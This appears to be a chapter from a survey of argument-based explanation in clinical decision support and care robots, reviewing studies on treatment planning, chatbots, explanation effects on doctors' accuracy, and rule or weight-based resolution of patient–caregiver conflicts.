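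In a 2013 study, Grando and colleagues compared an argument-based method with an earlier version that gave fewer explanations, and asked clinicians which presentation they preferred. According to Liedeker and colleagues, the clinicians in some situations preferred fewer explanations, and text over graphics. This preference doesn't show that fewer explanations were easier to understand or led to better care.

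Clinicians don't always prefer text, either. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) compared ways of explaining a model's advice on whether to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). Clinicians found a heatmap most useful. It combined trends over time with the model's reasoning, and describing both in text would take many sentences. A short chain of reasons may be easier to read as text.

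Three of Grando's co-authors, Moss, Sleeman and Kinsella, also studied how clinicians argue with each other. For *Persuasive Argument Schemes for Clinical Conflict Resolution*, they brought together two pairs of senior intensive-care clinicians who had earlier judged the same patient data differently. The researchers selected nine disagreements for one pair and eleven for the other.

In one case, the first clinician thought it odd that a patient's heart was pumping more blood after a dose of noradrenaline. The second replied that the patient's blood vessels had widened and the heart rate had risen. The first checked the data and found no rise in heart rate, which ruled out that version of the explanation. The second then suggested looking at the resistance of the blood vessels. This was consistent with widening, and the first conceded.

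The exchange has the structure of an argument graph, with a claim, an attack on it, and an attack on that attack. The clinicians could settle this disagreement by checking the patient's data. If the question had been whether to continue treating someone who wanted to stop, they might still have disagreed even if they agreed on all the data.

A system for such discussions also has to work out what someone means by "Why?" Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, distinguish three requests. A person may want an explanation of why a claim she accepts is true, a justification for a claim she rejects, or clarification of a term she doesn't understand. Their prototype lets medical experts make each request separately, and in an early user study it met the experts' needs for working together. The distinction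 would also be useful to a care robot, because a woman who asks why it called the nurse may already understand its reasoning and want it to defend its priorities.

### When clinical guidelines conflict

When a patient has several illnesses, the guidelines for each may give contradictory advice. In *ROAD2H*, Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023) describe a system that finds treatment plans without such conflicts. It uses assumption-based argumentation, the method behind the eldercare robot's graph. The researchers tried it on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways, in patients who may also have heart or kidney disease.

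One of their examples has four recommendations:

- R1: give a beta-agonist, an inhaled drug that opens the airways.
- R2: give a muscarinic antagonist, a different drug for the same purpose.
- R3: beware of beta-agonists, because they can disturb the heart's rhythm.
- R4: vaccinate against pneumococcal disease, because the patient is over 64.

R1 and R3 attack each other, and R2 is an alternative to R1. The system finds two extensions, {R2, R3, R4} and {R1, R4}, and turns each into a treatment plan.

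The formal method uses preferences and goals to choose between such plans. A preference ranks one recommendation above another. If the doctor ranks the heart warning above the beta-agonist, R1's attack on R3 fails, and only the first plan remains. A goal concerns what a plan achieves. A patient who most wants to avoid heart trouble has a reason to choose the first plan, while one who found that only the beta-agonist relieved her breathlessness might choose the second.

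The evaluation included neither clinicians nor patients. Heliant, the company whose health-record software hosted the system, simplified the screen so that every treatment a doctor ticked counted as equally preferred. The evaluation therefore left out the part of the method that would have represented a patient's values.

Five lung specialists at a Serbian hospital each used the system on 20 invented patients, because COVID-19 restrictions ruled out real ones. In 97% of cases they agreed with its assessment of how severe the disease was, and in 98% they agreed with one of its proposed plans.

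The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a doctor only had to accept one of several proposals. The system had also ranked the drug treatments by suitability, and the doctors often departed from its order:

| System's ranking of the treatment | Share of cases in which the doctor chose it |
|---|---|
| first | 31.3% |
| second | 33.3% |
| third | 24.2% |
| fourth | 9.1% |

In 27.3% of cases, the doctors accepted a plan only after removing recommendations with errors in the Serbian translation. In 72%, they chose the plan at the top of the screen, although the plans were in no meaningful order. They may have thought the top plan was the recommended one, or they may have been looking for the drug they had just ticked, which was in the top plan in the paper's example.

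That example also shows that an explanation can appear in the wrong place. The patient had heart disease, and the top plan included a beta-agonist. The system put the warning about the heart in an alternative plan that avoided the drug, so a doctor who read only the top plan could miss it.

In interviews, the specialists liked the range of options but wanted to enter more information about other illnesses. One thought the system would suit inexperienced doctors. The study shows that specialists found the advice acceptable, but not that they understood the arguments or chose better treatments because of them.

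### A chatbot for stroke patients

CONSULT, an argument-based system that patients use themselves, is meant to help people with long-term conditions, such as stroke survivors, follow a treatment plan at home. It combines readings from a blood pressure cuff and other sensors with the patient's health record, clinical guidelines, and the preferences of patient and doctor.

The system in *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) builds its advice from a medical version of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's template for practical reasoning. Under this template, a treatment should be considered if, given the facts about the patient, it promotes a particular goal. The critical questions cover matters such as side effects. A program works out which arguments are acceptable and puts them into prepared sentences.

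In the paper's example, a pregnant woman has a fever and headache from COVID-19, and EQRbot, the system's chatbot, advises paracetamol. Its first message gives the expected effect, the value the treatment promotes (her wellbeing), and the source of the advice (guidelines from NICE, which issues them for England). She can then ask why the bot relies on NICE or whether there are alternatives.

A user can type any question, and the chatbot replies with a stored explanation. To choose one, it removes common words from the question, reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, and finds the best match. It cannot change these explanations during a conversation, so the user has to restart the chat before the system can take new information into account.

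This makes EQRbot better at answering questions than at handling objections. If the woman with the blood pressure tablet typed that her doctor had cancelled the prescription, the bot would look for the stored explanation with the most similar wording, which might be the one that cites the prescription.

A seven-day pilot tested whether people found CONSULT usable and acceptable in their daily lives, with and without Connie, an earlier chatbot that offered a fixed menu of questions and replies. They were able to use the system over that period, but they missed the natural flow of a conversation with their GP.

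Based on a comparison of features, Castagna and colleagues present EQRbot as an improvement because it accepts free text, runs on a popular messaging app and puts more information into its first explanation. They were still planning a two-week study with patients, which would examine how people used the bot and how satisfied they were. Neither the pilot nor the planned study tests whether patients can tell when the advice is wrong.

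One of EQRbot's ten critical questions asks whether following the expert's opinion would promote a negative value. The method therefore allows moral objections, but the paper's sample conversation is about the source, its field of expertise and alternative treatments.

### Earlier trials of decision aids

Evidence about decisions themselves comes mainly from the work of John Fox, a British researcher who began building argument-based medical systems long before CONSULT. He and his colleagues developed PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can follow. *Linked Argumentation Graphs for Multidisciplinary Decision Support* (Xiao and Greer, 2023) explains that PROforma states the evidence as arguments for or against each option. A program can then weigh these arguments and rank the options, much as a person compares lists of pros and cons. This method doesn't need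 Dung's definitions of defence or extensions.

Walton, Fox and colleagues tested an early system of this kind in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (1997). Forty-two GPs prescribed drugs for 36 simulated patients. For each patient, they saw an alphabetical list of drugs, a list of preferred drugs, or the preferred list with explanations available. The typical GP overlooked a cheaper and equally effective drug in 50% of cases with the alphabetical list, 36% with the preferred list, and 35% when explanations were also available.

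The advice therefore improved prescribing, but the explanations added almost no further improvement. They may still have helped the GPs understand or trust the advice. Few studies separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanations, so a trial that compares an argument-based system with no system cannot show that the arguments caused any improvement.

This limitation applies to the most striking result. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (2006), Patkar, Fox and colleagues asked 24 breast clinicians to assess simulated patients with suspected cancer. The clinicians departed from the guidelines 60 times out of 120 without the computer's help and 16 times with it. Potentially critical errors fell from 16 to one.

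Specialists at the Royal Free Hospital in London tested a later system in meetings where they planned treatment for real breast cancer patients. Patkar, Fox and colleagues reported in 2012 that the system's recommendations followed the guidelines in 97% of cases, compared with 93.2% for the specialists' own. The team adopted the system for routine use.

In these trials, a decision counts as good if it follows the guidelines. This is a reasonable standard for many medical decisions, but a doctor's decision to depart from a guideline because the patient wants something else would not count as good.

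Xiao and Greer report that PROforma's arguments still work only inside its own software and cannot be linked to local health records. They propose connecting the argument graphs of different specialists. They demonstrate this on a breast cancer case but do not test it with clinicians.

Another early project, Carrel+, dealt with organ transplants. If doctors at the donor's hospital judge an organ unsuitable, it may be discarded even though a doctor elsewhere would have accepted it for a particular patient. Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues designed Carrel+ so that software agents for both sides exchange arguments before anyone discards the organ. One agent might argue that the lungs are unsuitable because the donor smoked, and the other might reply that the donor had no lung disease. A mediator compares the arguments with medical guidelines and the outcomes of similar past cases, and considers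 how reliable each side has been.

Carrel+ comes closer to a moral decision than the prescribing systems do, because someone has to decide how much risk a recipient should accept to avoid waiting for another organ. But its arguments were about whether an organ was medically suitable, not who deserved it most or how much risk was fair. Tolchinsky and others later developed a more general method for arguing about safety-critical actions. No trial seems to have measured whether Carrel+ saved organs or improved patients' outcomes.

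### When a good explanation supports bad advice

Fox's trials mostly measured what happened when the computer gave good advice. An explanation can also make people accept bad advice. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

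Every participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions: no explanation, a written explanation, a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI, and a written explanation with a heatmap. Three radiologists checked the AI's suggestions and rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who also had a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only a heatmap. Results were worst when the AI's suggestion was wrong but its written explanation was largely correct. People were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

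People also rated the written explanations highest on all five qualities in the survey. They thought the system with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the versions were equally accurate. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the text version, which did the most to make people accept wrong advice.

The written explanations described signs in the image and did not come from argument graphs. The result is still a warning for argument-based systems, because defeasible arguments can have true premises and a false conclusion. A robot might call the nurse and truthfully explain that the woman missed her dose, that her doctor prescribed it and that missed doses raise the risk of a stroke. If the doctor has since cancelled the tablet, the robot is wrong to call, but a nurse who checks those three statements will find that they are all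 true.

Argument graphs may offer some protection, since they can include objections. In the experiments with lay people, participants found an argument slightly less convincing if it had been attacked and defended than if nobody had attacked it. An explanation that mentions objections might therefore make doctors more cautious. Kayser and colleagues did not test this, and doctors would get no warning of objections missing from the graph.

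The most useful combination in the study was text with a heatmap. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, people who saw both the text and the heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation. The heatmap may have helped because it gave them something to compare with the X-ray. A robot could similarly show the prescription record, and the date it was last updated, next to its argument.

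Newer evidence suggests that training doctors to use AI does not remove the danger. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed a course on AI received advice from a language model. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given advice without such errors. The trial tested wrong advice as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the model's explanations contributed to the lower scores.

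### Evidence without a single recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed what he calls evaluative AI, in which the system gives people several options with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the decision to them. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that people who see a recommendation first may fixate on it, and then either rely on it too much or dismiss it without enough thought.

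They propose using weighted argument graphs to organize the evidence. Their medical illustration has three layers. Symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. Every argument has a base score of 0.5, and the calculation gives these final strengths:

| Treatment | Strength |
|---|---|
| antiviral drugs | 0.40 |
| antibiotics | 0.40 |
| bronchodilator (opens the airways) | 0.31 |

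The tie leaves a doctor with a choice. All three treatments also end up below their starting strength of 0.5, which means the arguments against each outweigh those in its favour. A ranking alone would not show this, so the doctor needs to see the strengths and the arguments behind them.

The method could also help the nurse decide what to do about the refused tablet. Suppose each option has a base score of 0.5, and DF-QuAD, the rule used earlier for weighted graphs, combines the reasons:

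| Option | For | Against | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit now | risk of a stroke (0.8) | her privacy (0.6) | 0.60 |
| leave her alone | her privacy (0.6) | risk of a stroke (0.8) | 0.40 |
| ask again after breakfast | her privacy (0.6) | risk from the delay (0.3) | 0.65 |

With only the first two options, the nurse would see a conflict between safety and privacy. The third option, a short delay, may protect most of both. But the invented figure of 0.6 for privacy already reflects a moral judgement. If the nurse raised it to 0.9, the score for leaving the woman alone would rise to 0.55 and the score for visiting now would fall to 0.45.

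Yin and colleagues want such rankings to follow certain principles. One is that adding evidence in favour of an option should never lower its rank. This is sensible for most evidence, but Prakken's jogging example is an exception. Another is that small changes in the evidence should not cause large reversals in the ranking, though they say it is unclear whether existing methods satisfy this principle. They also assume that someone has already built the graph correctly, and they call this step a bottleneck in practice.

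Their paper sets out a research programme but does not test it on users. Experiments by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for the general idea, though they used a statistical measure of evidence instead of an argument graph. People who saw the evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. The task was to estimate house prices, so the results may not carry over to clinics.

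A ranked list may also reintroduce a recommendation. If the Serbian specialists chose the top plan because of its position, doctors could do the same with a list that really is ordered by strength. Showing the options in random order might reduce this effect, but a busy doctor would take longer to find the strongest one.

Evaluative AI also works only if someone is available to decide. A doctor choosing between drugs can read the evidence before deciding. But if the woman is alone and has forbidden the robot to call anyone, the robot can't leave the choice to a nurse without disobeying her.

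### The moral questions nobody asked

None of these studies asked users to judge a machine's moral reasoning. (The glioblastoma experiment had no clinicians as users at all.) Yet moral questions are close to nearly every medical one:

| What users judged | A moral question close by |
|---|---|
| why a patient lost consciousness | whether to tell the licensing authority if she insists on driving |
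| which treatment plan suits a patient with COPD | whether she may accept a risk to her heart in order to breathe more easily |
| whether a home health system is usable | whether it should send her doctor readings she wants to keep private |
| how to treat breast cancer | whether to respect her refusal of a treatment likely to save her life |

The results still matter for machine ethics. People can approve of an explanation they wouldn't use themselves, and a clear explanation can make them accept a mistake. There is no reason to expect these problems to disappear when the subject is moral, and they may be harder to notice, because radiologists can usually agree on the correct reading of an X-ray, while a nurse persuaded to override a patient's refusal may never learn that the decision was wrong.

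The lack of an agreed answer also makes moral explanations harder to test. People who change their minds after hearing a robot's reasons may have been misled or may have learned something. Researchers could separate these possibilities in part by planting a factual error, such as a cancelled prescription, and counting how many people find it. They could also have one robot argue for calling the nurse and another argue against it, each to a different group, with the same facts and equally polished explanations. If most people in each group agreed with the robot they heard, its explanation would be persuading them more than helping them judge.

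## What has been tested with care robots?

Care robots face moral questions that the medical studies left out, such as whether a caregiver's judgement should prevail when the caregiver wants a patient to exercise more and the patient wants to do less. Aniol Civit and several co-authors at a robotics institute in Barcelona are designing robots that settle such disputes with weighted argument graphs.

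Their most detailed case is a robot that assesses frailty in older adults. It takes a patient through tests of balance and walking and asks about her health. If a test goes wrong, the robot has to decide whether to repeat it. The caregiver may want it repeated to get a valid measurement, but the patient may be tired, unwell or in a hurry.

### Should the patient repeat the test?

The method comes from *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025). The graph contains three kinds of argument: the caregiver's and patient's reasons, the robot's observations, and the two options, "repeat" and "do not repeat", which the other arguments support or attack. Both options have a base score of 0.5, so neither starts with an advantage. The researchers collected the possible reasons in design sessions with health professionals and care recipients. Before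 the tests begin, the caregiver and the patient select the reasons they agree with.

The robot calculates argument strengths with the quadratic energy model instead of DF-QuAD. The model adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E, then computes h = E²/(1 + E²), which lies between 0 and 1. When E is positive, the argument's base score b rises to b + (1 − b)h, and when E is negative, it falls to b − bh.

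In the first worked example, the caregiver has two reasons to repeat a failed test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and patients deserve a second chance. The patient has one reason not to repeat it, because she is short of time. All the base scores are 0.5. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and h is 0.2, so its strength is 0.6. "Do not repeat" gets 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat any failed test.

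Then the patient loses her balance. This observation supports another argument, that she may fall, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. That argument attacks "repeat", so E becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strength of "repeat" drops to 0.495 and that of "do not repeat" rises to 0.505, so the robot switches to "do not repeat".

The robot responds sensibly here, but by a narrow margin. If the caregiver had given one of the two reasons a base score of 0.65, E would have been 0.05 and the robot would have repeated the test despite the danger. The caregiver could also have selected a third reason, that the patient may be in poor condition. This graph includes that as a reason to repeat, so it would have raised the strength of "repeat" to 0.57. Enough ordinary reasons can outweigh a risk of injury, because the risk counts as just one more consideration.

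### Who can outweigh a fall warning?

Civit and colleagues ran the graph with every combination of reasons and observations, keeping all base scores at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat | Combinations | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | all 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| patient | the 120 with a risk of falling | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| caregiver | all 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
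| caregiver | the 245,760 with a risk of falling | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |

These are shares of combinations, not of patients. The risk of falling is present in 15 out of 16 combinations because any one of four warning signs activates it, but real patients may show these signs far less often.

The second and fourth rows differ in a way that the paper does not discuss. When there is a risk of falling, a patient who wants another try never gets one. Her best result is a tie, which requires that someone is there to watch her, that the robot has seen only one warning sign, and that the caregiver has given no reason against. But a caregiver who wants the test repeated can prevail over both the risk and the patient's objection. The caregiver's list contains three reasons that directly support repeating, while the patient's contains only one. Whoever drew up the lists therefore helped decide who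 could win, even though every argument had the same base score. (The patient can still decline to stand up, whatever the robot concludes.)

An argument's effect also depends on how far it is from the options in the graph. With every argument active in the case where the caregiver wants to repeat, each reason that bears directly on an option changes that option's strength by between 0.11 and 0.15. Replies to those reasons change it by about 0.01 or less. For example, if the patient says that a relative is waiting, the caregiver's answer that the tests won't take any longer has almost no effect. In one of Dung's graphs, an unanswered objection defeats its target completely, but here a person may achieve less by refuting the grounds for a reason than by adding another reason.

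The robot does not yet explain its choices. Civit and colleagues suggest basing explanations on these measures of influence and adding a safeguard against people who manipulate the graph.

### From a ranking to base scores

Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, ask users to rank arguments rather than give each one a number, since few patients could say whether their fear of falling deserves a 0.7 or a 0.8. Users can also say whether an argument matters as much as the next one, more, or much more.

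Their example is a robot that feeds someone who cannot eat unaided and must choose between a slow and a fast pace. The six arguments fall into three pairs:

- Safety: the patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress, and eating fast carries a low risk of dysphagia (trouble swallowing).
- Relaxation: eating slowly is not stressful, and the patient would feel calmer after telling a visiting niece something important.
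- Enjoyment: eating slowly is boring, and it leaves less time with the niece.

Suppose the user puts safety far above relaxation, and relaxation a little above enjoyment. The program gives safety a distance of 1. It adds 3 for a "much more" step and 1 for an ordinary step, so relaxation has a distance of 4 and enjoyment has a distance of 5. If the designer wants scores between 0.2 and 0.8, an argument at distance d gets 0.2 + 0.6 × (5 − d)/(5 − 1). Safety therefore gets 0.8, relaxation 0.35 and enjoyment 0.2.

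With these scores, the slow pace has a strength of 0.54 and the fast pace 0.40, so the robot feeds the patient slowly. If every argument had a base score of 0.5, the fast pace would be slightly stronger, at 0.505 compared with 0.5.

Civit and colleagues then generated 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings and compared three rules for calculating strengths. When the range of base scores was centred on 0.5, the quadratic energy model and the Euler-based rule produced the same pace in 98% of cases. DF-QuAD matched each of them in only about 85%. Without centring, its agreement with both fell to 81%.

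The paper concludes that the user's ranking is the main influence on the decision. That seems right for the clear-cut rankings it lists, but the choice of rule changed the pace in roughly one case in six. A patient would have no reason to suspect that the rule mattered. The rankings were random, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can rank their reasons consistently or would accept the resulting pace.

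A ranking also leaves out how likely something is. Someone who cares most about time with her niece would give the swallowing risk the same low base score whether it was one in a thousand or one in three. She may be entitled to accept a small risk for the sake of a conversation, but the robot shouldn't take that as acceptance of a large one.

By May 2026, the group had a robot that could carry out frailty assessments, but its work on resolving disputes consisted of theory, simulations and worked examples. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) lists as future work user studies with healthcare partners in Barcelona, using robots for frailty tests, feeding and help at home. Civit also wants the robot to work out how a change to the graph would affect later decisions, warn the user, and wait for confirmation, which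 would let a patient object before a decision takes effect.

### Arguing with a physical robot

Some people have argued with a robot, though not about care. *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making in a human-robot team* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) reports an experiment in which 60 people, nearly all undergraduates, played a treasure hunt with a robot. The robot searched an arena that the player could not enter, and it did not have enough energy to visit every room. Twenty-seven people played with physical robots and the rest with simulated ones.

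Everyone played with two robots. "Mary" went wherever the player sent it. With "Fiona", the player and the robot each planned a route, then exchanged arguments until they agreed on one. The player and Fiona also had to agree on whether a photograph showed a treasure. Players entered their side of the discussion through a restricted interface instead of speaking freely.

| Measure | Fiona compared with Mary |
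|---|---|
| time spent planning | longer |
| time spent carrying out the plan | shorter |
| distance travelled | shorter |
| score | higher |
| trust, ease of collaboration, understanding of the task | higher |
| sense of success, effort to communicate, mental demand | no significant difference |

Players strongly preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks. Azhar and Sklar had expected discussion to feel more demanding than giving orders, but it did not.

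The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of arguing, because Fiona also contributed a route from its own planning program, while players with Mary had to plan from a map without distance estimates. A robot that only displayed its suggested route might have produced much of the same improvement. Players also trusted Fiona more, but the study did not test whether they noticed when it was wrong.

The players and the robot shared the goal of a high score, so a better route served both, but a patient and a caregiver may have different goals. Fiona's rule that nobody acts until both sides agree would also work differently in a home, where it would favour whichever side preferred inaction. If the woman and the robot could not agree about her blood pressure tablet, she would miss the dose.

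### A robot that bends rules

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated eldercare robot that handles a missed medicine without an argument graph. The resident postpones a reminder, later acknowledges it, and still doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker.

The robot starts with two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a medication reminder but doesn't take the medication. It may break a rule if two conditions hold. First, the three most similar cases in its memory must favour breaking the rule, based on the opinions of an eldercare practitioner with more than ten years' experience. Second, the action must fit the robot's "character", which consists of settings for how much weight it gives to autonomy and wellbeing and how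 much risk it tolerates.

Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters in six cases that differed in the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. Two ethicists rated each result from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The 48 ratings average 4.1, and only one is below 3.

That rating of 2 went to a robot with moderate settings. The resident had missed two doses of a minor medicine, such as a painkiller, and the practitioner advised recording the next missed dose. The robot rejected this as too harmful to her wellbeing, and rejected calling the care worker as too great an intrusion on her autonomy. Each rejection was a reasonable concession to one value, but together they led the robot to keep nagging her to take the medicine.

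The second ethicist had a different complaint, about a case in which a resident had missed two doses of a medicine of medium importance, such as a blood pressure tablet. All four robots alerted the care worker at the first opportunity. The ethicist gave the robot that put wellbeing first a 5 for this, but gave the two that put autonomy first only a 3, expecting them to respect the resident's choice even against the practitioner's advice.

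Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether the robot acted in character. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone should have reported the resident, and no residents gave ratings.

The settings also can't express some wishes people might have. A woman who dreads pain and has stopped worrying about her blood pressure might want the robot to report a missed painkiller at once but only record a missed blood pressure tablet. No character would do this, because whatever makes it protective about the painkiller also makes it protective about the tablet. The robot's logs show which stored cases influenced it. A care facility can change the settings or correct a case, but the paper describes no way for the resident to do either.

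### Leaving the choice to people

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), working mainly at the University of York, leave the moral choice to people. They analyse a refusal of medicine with a decision ladder, a chart that psychologists use to break a decision into steps. The robot notices that a dose is due, recognizes a refusal and carries out the response. People decide beforehand whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy should prevail.

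They write the result as rules with "unless" clauses, which work like Pollock's defeaters:

| Medicine refused | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | gives it and calls for support immediately |
| critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | gives it and calls for support within two hours |
| not critical, such as a vitamin | does not give it, and counts the refusal |
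| not critical, refused ten times | calls for support and restarts the count |

A patient or nurse could read these rules and find faults in them, which is harder with a learned principle like the value-driven eldercare robot's. One obvious fault is that the first two rules have the robot give a critical medicine to someone who has refused it, without asking whether she understands the danger. The rules need another "unless" clause for clear-minded adults.

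A less obvious fault appears in the translation into code. The written rule allows two hours for medicines of moderate or low urgency, but the formal version allows it only for low urgency. A medicine of moderate urgency would therefore fall under the one-minute limit, which people who had approved the written rule would not have approved.

Townsend and colleagues want health workers, carers and patients to set the priorities, and suggest that they choose as if they did not know which of these roles they would have. The researchers had not yet gathered anyone's views, so the four rules are an illustration. The woman also has little part in settling the conflict, because unless she was consulted in advance, her refusal triggers a rule but cannot change it.

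*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) applies rules of this kind to an assistive robot called ALMI, which announces mealtimes and calls for help after a smoke alarm. The rules act as guardrails that monitor the robot's decisions while it runs, and people can revise them or temporarily override them. This makes correction technically easier, but a resident benefits only if she or someone acting for her is allowed to make the change.

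### What care adds to the problem

Most of these designs assume that a person knows what she wants and can say so. Someone with dementia may rank her reasons differently at breakfast and at supper. The feeding robot would then compute a different pace for each meal, though neither ranking is obviously the real one. She may also be unable to follow an explanation that healthy students understood only after discussing it.

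Cognitive impairment also affects what the robot's observations mean. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot gives recording a missed dose a good score for autonomy, on the assumption that the resident meant to miss it. If she had forgotten, the robot would be respecting a choice she never made. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot might have to assess the user's cognitive state. That assessment would be open to dispute, and if the robot wrongly judged the user to be confused, it could discount the objection that would correct its mistake.

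Patients also depend on the people they disagree with. A woman whose caregiver washes and dresses her may not want to select "I don't feel safe" while the caregiver is watching. The medication robot documents every interaction, and a care worker reviews the record several times a week, so a resident cannot complain to the robot in confidence. Civit and colleagues point out that a caregiver's arguments about health may be better grounded and might deserve higher base scores, but warn that this could systematically favour caregivers and reduce patients' autonomy. One remedy would be to give extra weight only to claims the caregiver can document, such as a recent fall.

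Under the York rules, a patient who refuses an urgent medicine has at most a minute to object. The frailty robot gives people longer, because they choose their reasons beforehand. But each patient takes the tests only once, so if she shows afterwards that the robot should not have repeated a test, the correction can help only later patients.

Some of the people affected by the robot's decisions never speak to it. In the second frailty example, the patient wants to repeat any failed test so that the result is accurate, and her reason has a base score of 0.7. The caregiver objects that too many patients are waiting, and this objection has a base score of 0.9. "Do not repeat" wins by 0.52 to 0.48. After several cancellations, the caregiver lowers the objection's base score to 0.6, and "repeat" wins by 0.505 to 0.495.

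The outcome affects the patients in the waiting room, but their interest enters the graph only through the caregiver, who also sets its strength. The patient being tested can't see the waiting room, so she would have had no grounds to object if the caregiver had forgotten to lower the score. The robot could get the number of people waiting from the appointment system and show it to both the caregiver and the patient. Someone would still have to decide how many minutes other people should wait for the sake of an accurate test.

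## Where do the arguments come from, and can language models supply them?

The frailty robot could take account of the people in the waiting room only because somebody had written an argument about them. A semantics determines what follows from the arguments in a graph, but not whether an argument is missing or rests on a false premise. The arguments must come from another source, such as a panel of experts, a teacher whose verdicts the robot generalizes, or a language model.

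### Adding one "unless" at a time

The "unless" rules for refused medicines belong to a method called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the method on a robot that helps people dress at home.

They start from broad principles and look for something the robot can do to act on each one. For example, they treat obeying instructions as a proxy for respecting autonomy. The robot has voice recognition and can control the curtains, so the first rule is that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

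Next they ask what could go wrong. The user may be undressed, so they add "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. Then they check the longer rule the same way. Refusing to open her curtains may upset her badly, so they add "unless the user is highly distressed", in which case the robot opens them. The last clause that applies takes precedence, as it also does in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026).

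| User who asks for open curtains | First rule | With one "unless" | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| dressed | open | open | open |
| undressed and calm | open | keep closed | keep closed |
| undressed and highly distressed | open | keep closed | open |

The finished rule still has gaps. The robot refuses a woman who calmly says she doesn't mind being seen, but obeys one who screams. If she is distressed because her arm is stuck in a sleeve, the robot will expose her to the street. More clauses could deal with both cases, and Townsend and colleagues suggest another for night-time, when the lights are off. They don't think anyone can complete the list, and recommend stopping when further work no longer increases confidence in the rule.

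*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) shows how to translate such rules into classical logic. The curtain rule becomes a single condition: if she asks, open the curtains when she is dressed or highly distressed, and otherwise keep them closed. The people who write the rule therefore do most of the defeasible reasoning. The robot can respond to changes in her clothing or distress, but if she raises an objection the rule's writers didn't foresee, somebody has to rewrite the rule.

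The method takes a lot of time and involves many people. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public to take part, and every new clause needs another check. They call their paper a proof of concept and set many practical difficulties aside. They accept that discussion won't resolve every moral conflict, and warn that people who disagree about an issue would also disagree about whether the machine's answer was legitimate.

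Even a short rule can contain a serious mistake. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* gives an example from ALMI, the assistive robot that announces mealtimes. If ALMI finds someone on the floor, it must call for help within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time. An unconscious woman cannot agree, so the robot would leave her without help. An automatic checker found the problem, but only because someone had specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. The corrected rule limits the exception to people who respond, so the robot also needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking if she is okay.

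A second check found a clash with the rule that the robot must call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, one rule requires a call by the third minute and the other forbids it until the fourth. The researchers resolved the clash by shortening the ban to one minute, but the rule now protects a conscious person's refusal for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the longer ban when no alarm sounds.

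Ethicists and lawyers find such clashes hard to follow in a checker's raw output. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to explain them in ordinary language. This makes it easier for more people to take part. The person who will live with the robot may still be absent, though, because her preferences may not be known until the robot arrives.

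### Learning from a teacher's verdicts

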